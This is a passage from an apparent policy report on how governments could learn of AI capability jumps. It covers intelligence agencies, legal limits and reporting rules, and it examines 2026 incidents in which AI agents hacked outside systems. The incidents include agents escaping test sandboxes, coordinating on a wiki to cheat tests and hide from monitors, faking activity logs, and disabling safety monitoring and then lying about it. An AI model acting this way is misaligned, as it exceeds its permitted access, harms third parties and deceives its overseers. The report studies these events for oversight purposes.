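If both labs held their models for two months before release, the internal lag was also eight months. If the Chinese lab instead held its model for six months, the lag was only four. These holding times are hypothetical. An agency would need to know how long DeepSeek actually held its model, which CAISI's tests cannot show.

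The agencies have also published some of what they know about how Chinese labs work. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the firms had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The advisory also lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

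Much of that detail could have come from the American companies' own server records, so it does not show that the agencies have sources inside the six firms. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused some of the six of distillation earlier in the year. Server records can also suggest where a lab is weak, since one that spends months copying another's coding skill is probably behind in coding. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these firms' strategy. If the agencies are right, a large secret Chinese lead is less likely, although a lab could copy one skill while leading in another.

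None of this evidence measures an unreleased Chinese model. The agencies may secretly have such information, but the public record does not show that they do.

### A bomb test detected in five days

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan, and did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on a paper filter. Other flights collected more, and chemists found fresh fission products in the samples. A panel of scientists led by Vannevar Bush reviewed the evidence and agreed that it was consistent with an atomic explosion. President Truman told the public on 23 September, 25 days after the test.

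On 20 September, a CIA memorandum on the Soviet atomic programme still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb three weeks before the memorandum, and an air filter had first picked up radioactivity 17 days before it. The CIA's estimators had evidently not taken the air samples into account.

Analysts' forecast of the first Soviet atomic explosion was nearly four years out because they had to infer Soviet progress from fragments of information about materials and factories. Air sampling could detect the explosion without any knowledge of the Soviet programme, but it took preparation, and the US Air Force had been responsible for detecting foreign atomic explosions since 1947. The sampling did not detect the reactor that had been making plutonium since 1948.

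The memorandum is also relevant to the warning gap because it shows that one part of a government can hold decisive evidence while another writes advice without it. The same could happen today if a lab told only the NSA about a new capability.

### What would a capability jump give off?

No known signal reveals a capability jump inside an AI lab as reliably as radioactive debris revealed open-air nuclear tests. Every such test produces debris, the wind carries it across borders, and little else produces the same mixture.

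The data centre of the imaginary lab whose checkpoint became able to attack water plants on 2 March used about as much electricity that day as the day before. The chips had arrived months earlier, and no information about the new skill left the building. If the lab had stopped training and set the model to work on its own research, the site would still have looked like a busy data centre.

Agencies could look for other signs, though they would have to infer what each one means. A lab might stop publishing on a subject, tighten its security, or move computing power from customers to its own researchers. Software companies might suddenly receive reports of many serious flaws, or a run of difficult mathematical results might appear. But a lab can choose not to publish its results or report the flaws it finds, and the other changes have ordinary explanations.

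An example with invented figures shows how weak such signs are. Suppose a jump happens in one month out of 50, and the lab lowers its customers' usage limits in 50 per cent of those months and, because chips are scarce, in 10 per cent of ordinary months. An analyst who sees lower limits should put the chance of a jump at only about 9 per cent. Any sign that is common in ordinary months has the same problem.

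The air samplers had false alarms too. All 111 alerts before the Soviet one had natural causes. Chemists could tell the difference by examining the dust. But to confirm a suspected capability jump, an agency would have to test the model or read the lab's results, which requires the access that the indirect signs were supposed to replace.

An unreleased model can also leave traces outside the lab that its developer did not intend, as in July when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders saw this trace only because the models had already affected them, so it came too late to serve as a warning.

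### What US agencies may not do at home

An executive order, a statute and the Constitution all limit collection on American labs. A president acting alone can change only the first.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs the US intelligence agencies and treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies can gather information about US persons only for listed purposes, under rules the Attorney General has approved. Foreign intelligence is one of those purposes, but the order defines it as information about foreign governments, organisations and people. The order also bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities, such as training a model in San Francisco. It restricts undercover participation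 in American organisations as well, so an agency could not simply have an officer take a job at a lab and report back.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covers wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States. To target someone there, the government normally has to persuade a special court that they are probably a foreign power or its agent. A Chinese spy on a lab's staff would qualify, but the lab would not. Congress added section 702 in 2008 to make it easier to collect foreigners' communications. It barred agencies from using the section to target Americans, or to target a foreigner as a pretext for reaching a particular person in the United States.

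The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups even when it cited national security. To get an ordinary criminal warrant, investigators must show probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime, and building a very capable model is not a crime.

In Britain, by contrast, the legal test for targeted interception does not depend on nationality, so a lab in London has no automatic exemption. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows such interception if a minister and a judge approve a warrant as necessary and proportionate, for example in the interests of national security. But a warrant would be hard to justify while the government could ask the lab for the information, and no public evidence suggests that it has sought one. Most frontier labs are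 American, and spying on them would put at risk an intelligence partnership with the United States that matters far more to Britain than early sight of one model.

### The lawful routes that remain

The simplest way for intelligence agencies to learn about a new model is for the lab to tell them, as Anthropic did before announcing Mythos Preview. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that his agency wanted "access to all the models" and was in extensive talks with developers. He would not say whether any company had supplied an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). "Access" could also mean using a finished product through a company's website, which would give little early warning.

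Counterintelligence gives agencies another reason to talk to labs. In December, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA was working with AI companies against foreign spies. The agency did not say whether it had also asked them to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, as earlier reports had alleged. If it had, officials must have known something about that research, though some of it was already public. More generally, someone who helps a lab protect its weights is likely to learn which weights the lab most wants to protect. This is an inference, and a lab could ask for security advice without describing what it is protecting.

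Agencies could also learn about an American model by intercepting the messages of a foreign government that had spied on the lab. If Chinese officials discussed stolen test results, for example, the NSA could lawfully target their messages because they are foreigners abroad, though rules on Americans' information would limit what it could keep and share. No public case shows this happening, and the rival government would already have the information before US agencies learned of it.

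The government can ask for information as a customer, through its contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a contract clause could give officials notice of an upgrade, but only to a model they had already bought. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can make exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence, so a dispute need not end all contact.

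Any order to hand over information has to come from elsewhere in government. By law, the CIA has no subpoena power. Prosecutors can subpoena a company during a criminal investigation, and congressional committees can demand documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file special reports without suspecting them of an offence. It used this power in January 2024 to ask about large technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Its remit is competition and consumer protection, so a lab might challenge an order that covered only its models' hacking ability.

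Emergency powers go further, and a president could try to use the Defense Production Act to revive the survey of training runs. Export controls, which the government used on Fable 5 in June, are better for acting on information than for gathering it, because officials must already know which model they are worried about.

### Which American agencies have the job

The NSA has the largest AI role among the intelligence agencies. It decides which models meet the government's secret cyber threshold and runs the AI Security Center, which it now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA's page *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the centre's purpose as defending AI systems against attack and theft, in partnership with industry. The centre is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with companies.

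In his October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, President Biden directed the NSA's centre to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of models' cyber skills. He also directed CAISI's predecessor to test frontier models before release, with the developers' agreement. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance, but much of the work continues under Executive Order 14409 and CAISI's own agreements.

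Under the replacement, the director of national intelligence must prioritise collection on foreign AI, including its technology, uses and the policies behind it. For American labs, the NSA's centre and others must form partnerships with "willing" companies by early October. These can include joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work, notes that the memorandum gives the Commerce Department no role. A classified annex was due in September, so outsiders cannot see every instruction.

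Congress has taken a similar approach. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states, and allows it to work with companies on a voluntary basis. Both chambers' intelligence committees approved further measures in 2026. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) wants to expand the role of the NSA's centre and pay for more access to frontier models. The Senate version, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would do the following:

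- run a three-year pilot in which the NSA's centre shares threat intelligence with frontier developers;
- open a test-bed at the centre to outside researchers, including for tests of models before deployment;
- let intelligence staff spend time at technology companies and bring the experience back;
- state that the director of national intelligence has no subpoena or police powers;
- limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

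The committee's report also directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to ask AI companies to provide information voluntarily. The topics it lists all concern foreign misuse, theft or sabotage, not the capabilities of a lab's own unreleased models, so a lab could answer every question fully without disclosing a jump in those capabilities. On 8 December the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) added an intelligence act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet become law.

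The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, puts the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Its other members include the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump's description of its work includes outreach to companies, consumers and religious organisations, but not intelligence collection. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Holding both jobs could help Clayton get a warning to the president faster, but the task force did not give him new power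 to look inside a lab, and the FTC's chairman has more legal power to contribute than he does.

### Should agencies collect more on American labs?

The main argument for using intelligence agencies to monitor labs is that every voluntary channel fails if a lab decides to keep quiet. Foreign intelligence services will not rely on voluntary disclosure. If they have penetrated a lab that has not told its own government what it has built, an adversary could learn of a capability jump first. The government would then be planning its defences with less information than the adversary has.

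But American intelligence agencies have a long record of abuse. In 1975 and 1976 the Senate's Church Committee documented how they had spied on citizens who had done nothing wrong, and its findings led to FISA. A lab's internal messages would contain its employees' political opinions and details of their private lives as well as its test scores. Officials could also use the messages in a dispute with the company. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military use, and Anthropic sued. An administration that could secretly read Anthropic's messages might learn its legal strategy as well as details of its next model.

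The June memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but the privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Covert collection could also lead labs to tell the government less voluntarily. In 2013, press reports alleged that the NSA had tapped the links between Google's data centres abroad, and Google hurried to encrypt them. A lab that suspected its own government of spying on it might write less down or test its models for fewer dangerous skills, which could leave the agencies knowing less than before. It might also lose foreign customers.

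The NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a lab that tells it about a new hacking skill cannot be sure whether the agency will defend against it or use it. An official at the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center told The Washington Times (2024) that the centre's work with companies played no part in offensive operations. But the agency has since used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, Defense One reports, citing The New York Times. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, according to Horizon.

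These objections apply mainly to secret collection. A lab can read an open legal demand, challenge it in court and withhold its employees' private messages. A lab that was prepared to lie could still evade such a demand, but it would be committing a crime by lying to federal investigators, whereas it can usually say nothing about a new model without breaking the law.

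## How quickly did governments learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. Some officials learned of the break-ins within days and others only after months. A company can be slow to notice what its agents have done, or slow to tell anyone. In the best-documented case, the breach of an Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and at least 29 more to tell the government.

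| Incident | Event (2026) | Company's discovery | First notice to a government | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | By 16 July from the victim; by 21 July from OpenAI | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 8 days to discovery, then 2 at most to notice from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | 54 days at most to discovery, then 29 at least to notice |
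| OpenAI: German wiki | From mid-May | Unknown | By 7 September | 4 September | About 112 days from start to publication |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Unknown | By 18 September | 11 September | At least 103 days from event to publication |
| OpenAI: weakened monitoring (two cases) | Not established | Not established | Not established | 20 October | Not established |
| Anthropic: four break-ins | Not established | Not established | By 31 July for the first disclosed | 30 July to 9 September | Not established |
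| Meta and Google: break-ins during tests | Not established | Not established | Not established | August (Meta); September (Google) | Not established |

### The Medicare breach

An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and hacked a Medicare statistics portal instead. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament.

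OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The size of that search helps to explain the delay in finding the breach, but not the delay that followed, because by then the company knew whose portal its agent had entered.

At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". The company said the agent had read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned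 of the breach nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach occurred.

The government was responsible for most of those last nine days of delay, though OpenAI contributed by sending its report to a public inbox. Such an inbox is a sensible place to report a software flaw, but the staff who read it have no particular reason to call the prime minister's office, which makes it a poor way to tell a government that an AI agent has broken into one of its systems.

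### Hugging Face: late discovery, quick disclosure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in at Hugging Face back two months, to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal software store. On 26 May an agent used the same store to reach the internet, which was supposed to be impossible. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the store and restarted their hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

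Agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the next day its investigators connected the activity to the attack Hugging Face had already made public. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, one day after making that connection.

The victim, Hugging Face, gave the government its first notice. The company said on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed it. But neither Hugging Face nor the police knew whose agent it was. Officials had learned of the attack within five days, but did not know that an American lab had an unreleased model capable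 of carrying it out.

The discovery delay is eight days only if counted from the alert of 19 July. If the sighting in late May counts as discovery, OpenAI had the first signs about six weeks before the breach and took eight weeks to make them public. The company accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using hindsight from this incident. No such monitor was running on the tests involved during the incident.

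Outside investigators could not determine what OpenAI's managers knew in May. The company let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, Mission Local reported. That excluded both the May sighting and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own computing cluster. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated.

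### Incidents that outsiders found first

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site. The agents used it to swap tips about cheating on tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

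OpenAI has not said when it found out. The activity stopped abruptly after people or entities with links to OpenAI visited the wiki, and the researchers inferred that staff had shut the agents down. The agents were active for roughly two months from mid-May, so if the researchers are right, OpenAI knew by about mid-July, seven weeks before the Reuters story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

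OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it considered it "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. This defense has some merit, since OpenAI had described a much worse break-in six weeks earlier. But the wiki's operators had not heard about the incident on their own site, and an official counting incidents would have missed it.

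On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced what seemed to be OpenAI's agents to a dozen further websites. Two days later, outside researchers published their allegations about RubyGems concerning agents' activity in May. According to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, Reuters had reported around the end of July that OpenAI's own review had uncovered additional escapes. OpenAI therefore discovered some of the cases weeks before they were disclosed.

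In mid-September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for models acting against their developers' intentions. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's October story *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These may include some of the incidents in the table. Any June case published in October was more than three months old when the public learned of it.

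OpenAI seems to have moved faster with the cases it described on 20 October. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that agents in two recent cases treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

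### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a government tester

Anthropic's four incidents also happened during hacking tests. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company said it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic blamed both the error and the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

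Meta's case became public in August, when CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's became public in September, when The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems.

All of these disclosures came after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. The other labs may have searched their records only once they knew what to look for, or they may have known earlier and found it easier to speak after a competitor had gone first. The order of publication fits both explanations.

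Britain's AISI learned of one set of incidents directly, because they occurred in its own tests. In August it disclosed that agents powered by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions, and that one had created fake online identities to get into secure systems (Cai, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). AISI described some of the activity as "sustained", so even a specialist government tester did not stop its agents at once.

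### Were the incidents reportable?

A report may exist even if the regulator and the company have said nothing about it publicly, and California's first anonymised summary is not due before January 2027.

| Incident | SB 53 | EU rules | Known report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Disputed | Yes, to the EU |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Unclear | Not established |
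| German wiki | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes, to the EU |
| RubyGems | Probably not | Depends on what the agents did | No formal EU report by 18 September |
| Weakened monitoring | Possibly | Probably not | Not established |
| Anthropic's four | Probably not | Disputed | EU informed of the first; formal report not established |
| Meta and Google | Probably not | Disputed | Not established |

Nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of these cases, which rules out most of SB 53's categories. The remaining category is deception that subverts a developer's controls, and the Hugging Face case comes closer to fitting that category than the state's answer suggests. Agents faked parts of their own activity logs. They were taking a hacking test, so the law's exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. The deception would still have to show a material increase in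 catastrophic risk. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

OpenAI's October cases may fit that category better. An agent weakened the company's monitoring during what looks like routine work, then lied about it. If the lie helped it avoid oversight, whether the incident required a report would depend only on the question of catastrophic risk. If Anthropic is right that its four incidents involved no concealment, they would fall outside the category.

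OpenAI linked its incident to Hugging Face on 20 July. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI's report was due by 25 July if the duty applied. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI gave its first notice before the deadline, but the date of its formal report is not public.

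Lawyers still disagree about whether the duty applied. Bastians and Herbosch think it did, while Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the AI Act's research exclusion probably exempted the break-in from the reporting rules. The same exclusion could cover the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, which also began as tests. Meta could also argue that it never signed the Code, whose list of serious incidents is broader than the Act's.

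Reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the EU about the hijacked German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed receiving a report on 7 September, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's confirmation is the better evidence because it comes from a named official. He would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it before or after journalists found the story.

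In the Medicare case, if the breach counted as serious under the Code, OpenAI's report was due by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. But that report would have gone to the EU. Neither the EU's rules nor California's SB 53 requires a lab to tell the government whose systems its agent has entered, unless, under SB 53, lives are at imminent risk.

### How governments responded

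Australia reacted most strongly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). By then officials feared the incident might have compromised three other government systems. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The tabled messages also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

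In Europe, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen announced the AI Office's requests for information at a summit in Dublin in October. She said that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and lawyers have asked whether the EU AI Act needs an update to cover models that escape from a test.

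American legislators had less success. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, which the law allowed. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

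### What officials learned about capability

Officials already knew that frontier models could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The US government had temporarily restricted OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology to keep it from adversaries (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The break-ins confirmed that the models could find and exploit such flaws in the defended systems of real companies.

The main attacker at Hugging Face was a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. The public learned of the model because of the attack. It is unclear whether any government had examined it or knew about it.

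The most useful new evidence concerned groups of agents. About 1,200 agents found the improvised message board, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work, passed on stolen credentials and built on one another's discoveries, so they could do more together than any one could alone. Testers who run one agent per task would miss this, and a higher score on the same test might not reveal it. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about the techniques on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI published its full technical account on 26 August, 92 days after an agent first reached the internet.

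The incidents are hard to interpret as measurements of hacking skill, though. Many of the agents were stuck on problems that might have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the scoring system required more. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer. The model's underlying ability was presumably the same with or without them, so the difference was in its behaviour.

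The Medicare breach was weaker evidence of capability. An agent got into a public statistics portal without a password, and an official reading OpenAI's email would have learned more about the portal's weaknesses than about the model. OpenAI did not need to describe in the email how the agent compared with earlier ones, or whether it could have broken into a better-defended system.

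## Would these channels reveal an internal capability jump in time?

These channels would probably reveal a capability jump in time if a cooperative lab were about to hand the model to partners, but probably not if a lab kept the model for its own research. The break-ins of 2026 had victims who could raise the alarm, but when a model becomes much more capable, people outside the lab may notice nothing. Officials therefore depend on what the lab has to report and what it chooses to share.

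### What starts the clock

A warning is useful if it reaches an official (T₃) early enough for the government to respond before the capability has effects outside the lab (T₄). A particular event triggers each channel. Ideally that event would come soon after the capability first exists (T₁) or the lab recognises it (T₂).

| Channel | Trigger | Recipient | Latest date for notice | What the recipient learns about capability | Can the recipient act? |
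|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | The lab knows that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Two weeks later | Nothing beyond the model's size | Yes, it can demand documents and test the model, if the AI Act covers it |
| EU safety framework | The notice, or a change that makes the framework inadequate | AI Office | About five weeks after the notice; no fixed date for updates | When the lab expects to reach its next risk tier | Yes, as above |
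| EU Model Report | Release on the EU market | AI Office | Release day, or 15 business days later with an interim report | Detailed test results | Yes, and it can restrict sales |
| EU incident report | Serious harm or a serious security breach | AI Office | 2 to 15 days after the lab learns of it | What the model did | Yes |
| California internal-use summary | The lab's own schedule | Cal OES | Normally every three months | Whatever the lab includes | Barely; it can advise and warn |
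| California transparency report | Making a model available to third parties | The public | Day of deployment | A summary of risk assessments | It gives officials no new powers |
| California incident report | One of four kinds of incident, mostly involving harm | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery | What happened | It can alert federal agencies |
| US voluntary framework | A planned release to partners | NSA and other agencies | None; access starts at most 30 days before | Whatever officials find by testing | It can strengthen defences but not block the release |
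| CAISI and AISI agreements | The lab offers a model | CAISI or AISI | None | The testers' own results | They can brief other agencies |
| Outside assessors | The lab invites them in | The lab, then the public | None | Findings, after redactions | Only once officials read them |
| Employees | An employee decides to report | State Attorney General or a federal authority | None | Whatever the employee knows | Doubtful if the lab has broken no law |
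| Intelligence | An agency's own priorities | The agency, then policymakers | None | Fragments, mostly about foreign labs | Yes, but it may collect little on American labs |

None of the fixed deadlines starts at T₂. The EU notice comes before the capability exists, when nobody can describe it. Incident reports mostly come after T₄, and nearly everything else depends on a release date or on somebody's choice.

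The EU's rules come closest to covering T₂. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a lab to reassess its safety framework if it has good reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example because a model has developed materially different capabilities. The lab must then make any update "without undue delay". If the framework's forecast of the lab's next risk tier moved up by one, an attentive official could infer that the lab had just reached the tier below. But the lab decides when a reassessment is necessary, and the Code sets no fixed deadline for completing it.

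The timetables below use the same imaginary lab as before. The capability appears on day 0, 91 days after training starts, and the lab's tests find it on day 21. A government needs 90 days to protect its utilities. The lab obeys every rule and takes part in the voluntary US framework, but volunteers nothing else.

### A release to partners after 90 days

The European Commission gets the first notice, on day −77, but learns only that a large model is coming. If this is the lab's first systemic-risk model, its safety framework follows by about day −42. An established lab could probably rely on its existing framework, whose forecast might be months old.

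US agencies can learn of the capability itself on day 60, if the lab gives them the full 30 days. California's summary might arrive sooner. It can include the finding only after day 21, so if the lab files every 91 days, the first summary that could include it is due between day 21 and day 112. If the lab finishes its assessment at once and mentions the result, there is a 43 per cent chance that this summary arrives before day 60. At worst, it arrives three weeks after the partners have received the model.

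Access on day 60 may give officials just enough time. Suppose the lab releases the model to the public nine weeks after its partners get it, as Anthropic did with a Mythos-class model, and criminals attack a utility the same day. That is day 153, so officials have had 93 days, three more than they needed. They would have had no margin if the lab had given them access 27 days before its partners instead of 30. Even with 30 days, they would have finished a day late if they had first spent four days testing the model, the time AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

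### A year of internal research

Now suppose the lab uses the model only for its own AI research and gives it to nobody else until day 365. The Commission might still get its notice on day −77, but a lab that had never planned to sell the model could argue that the AI Act did not apply. In that case, the first official notice would be California's summary, due by day 112. Two or three more would follow before the year ended.

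Cal OES might learn very little from them. Only the lab's staff can use the model, so the lab could honestly rate the risk from internal use as low even if the model could break into water plants. The lab would not have to mention that its research had sped up, because SB 53 does not count faster research as a catastrophic risk in itself. US agencies would not get access until day 335, a warning gap of eleven months.

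Outside assessors could reveal the change of pace sooner. If a team arrived on day 21 and took as long as METR did at Anthropic, it would publish on day 106. But it might have only a few measurements from the three weeks since the jump, whereas METR could compare a year of faster progress with what came before. An employee could call a federal authority on day 21, but their legal protection would be doubtful if they could report only that research had sped up. An accident could also expose the model, as happened when a research model that OpenAI never meant to release attacked Hugging Face, but by then the harm would have begun.

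If the lab doesn't release the model, T₄ may be the day a rival builds something similar. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. A rival with the same lag would match the capability around day 243, so the government would need to know 90 days earlier, by day 153. A candid California summary would arrive in time, but the federal access window would open three months after the rival had caught up. The eight-month estimate compares public releases, so the real lag could be shorter or longer.

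### A small model, or better methods on an old one

The lab might instead get the same capability from a much smaller training run. With a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have to notify the Commission but would not have to send California an internal-use summary for that model. With a run of 8 × 10²⁴, it would have to do neither.

The US framework suits this case better because the order, as published in the Federal Register, defines a covered frontier model by its cyber ability and sets no minimum for computing power. If the small model goes to partners on day 90, officials can again have access on day 60, which is probably the first notice any government gets. If the lab keeps the model for itself, officials have no set date for learning about it. An employee could still report it, since California's whistleblower rules have no computing threshold.

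A lab might instead improve a model it already sells by adding new tools, letting it work longer on each task and putting it through another round of reinforcement learning. The EU treats the result as the same model, so the lab need not send a new notice. It must update its Model Report before it sells the improved version. If only its staff use that version, the Code's only fixed deadline is the six-monthly update for a lab's most capable models, so the AI Office might not hear of the change until about day 190.

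Cal OES could learn of the jump by day 112, but only if the original training and the new round of training together used more than 10²⁶ operations. The tools and the longer working time don't count toward that total. The lab would probably start selling the improved version within weeks, and officials could then try it like any other customer.

### What a delay costs

At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured, m months multiply the length of task AI models can complete by

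2^(m/3.6).

The delays built into the American rules therefore cost the following:

- 15 days, California's ordinary deadline for incident reports: a factor of about 1.10;
- 30 days, the longest federal access window: about 1.21;
- three months, the usual interval between California's summaries: about 1.78.

Suppose Cal OES reads that a lab's best model can complete 27-hour tasks, but the test is three months old. If the trend has held, the lab's best model can now complete tasks of about 48 hours. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold over the year of internal research. If AI doubled the lab's pace, and this halved the time task length takes to double, task length would grow about a hundredfold over the same year.

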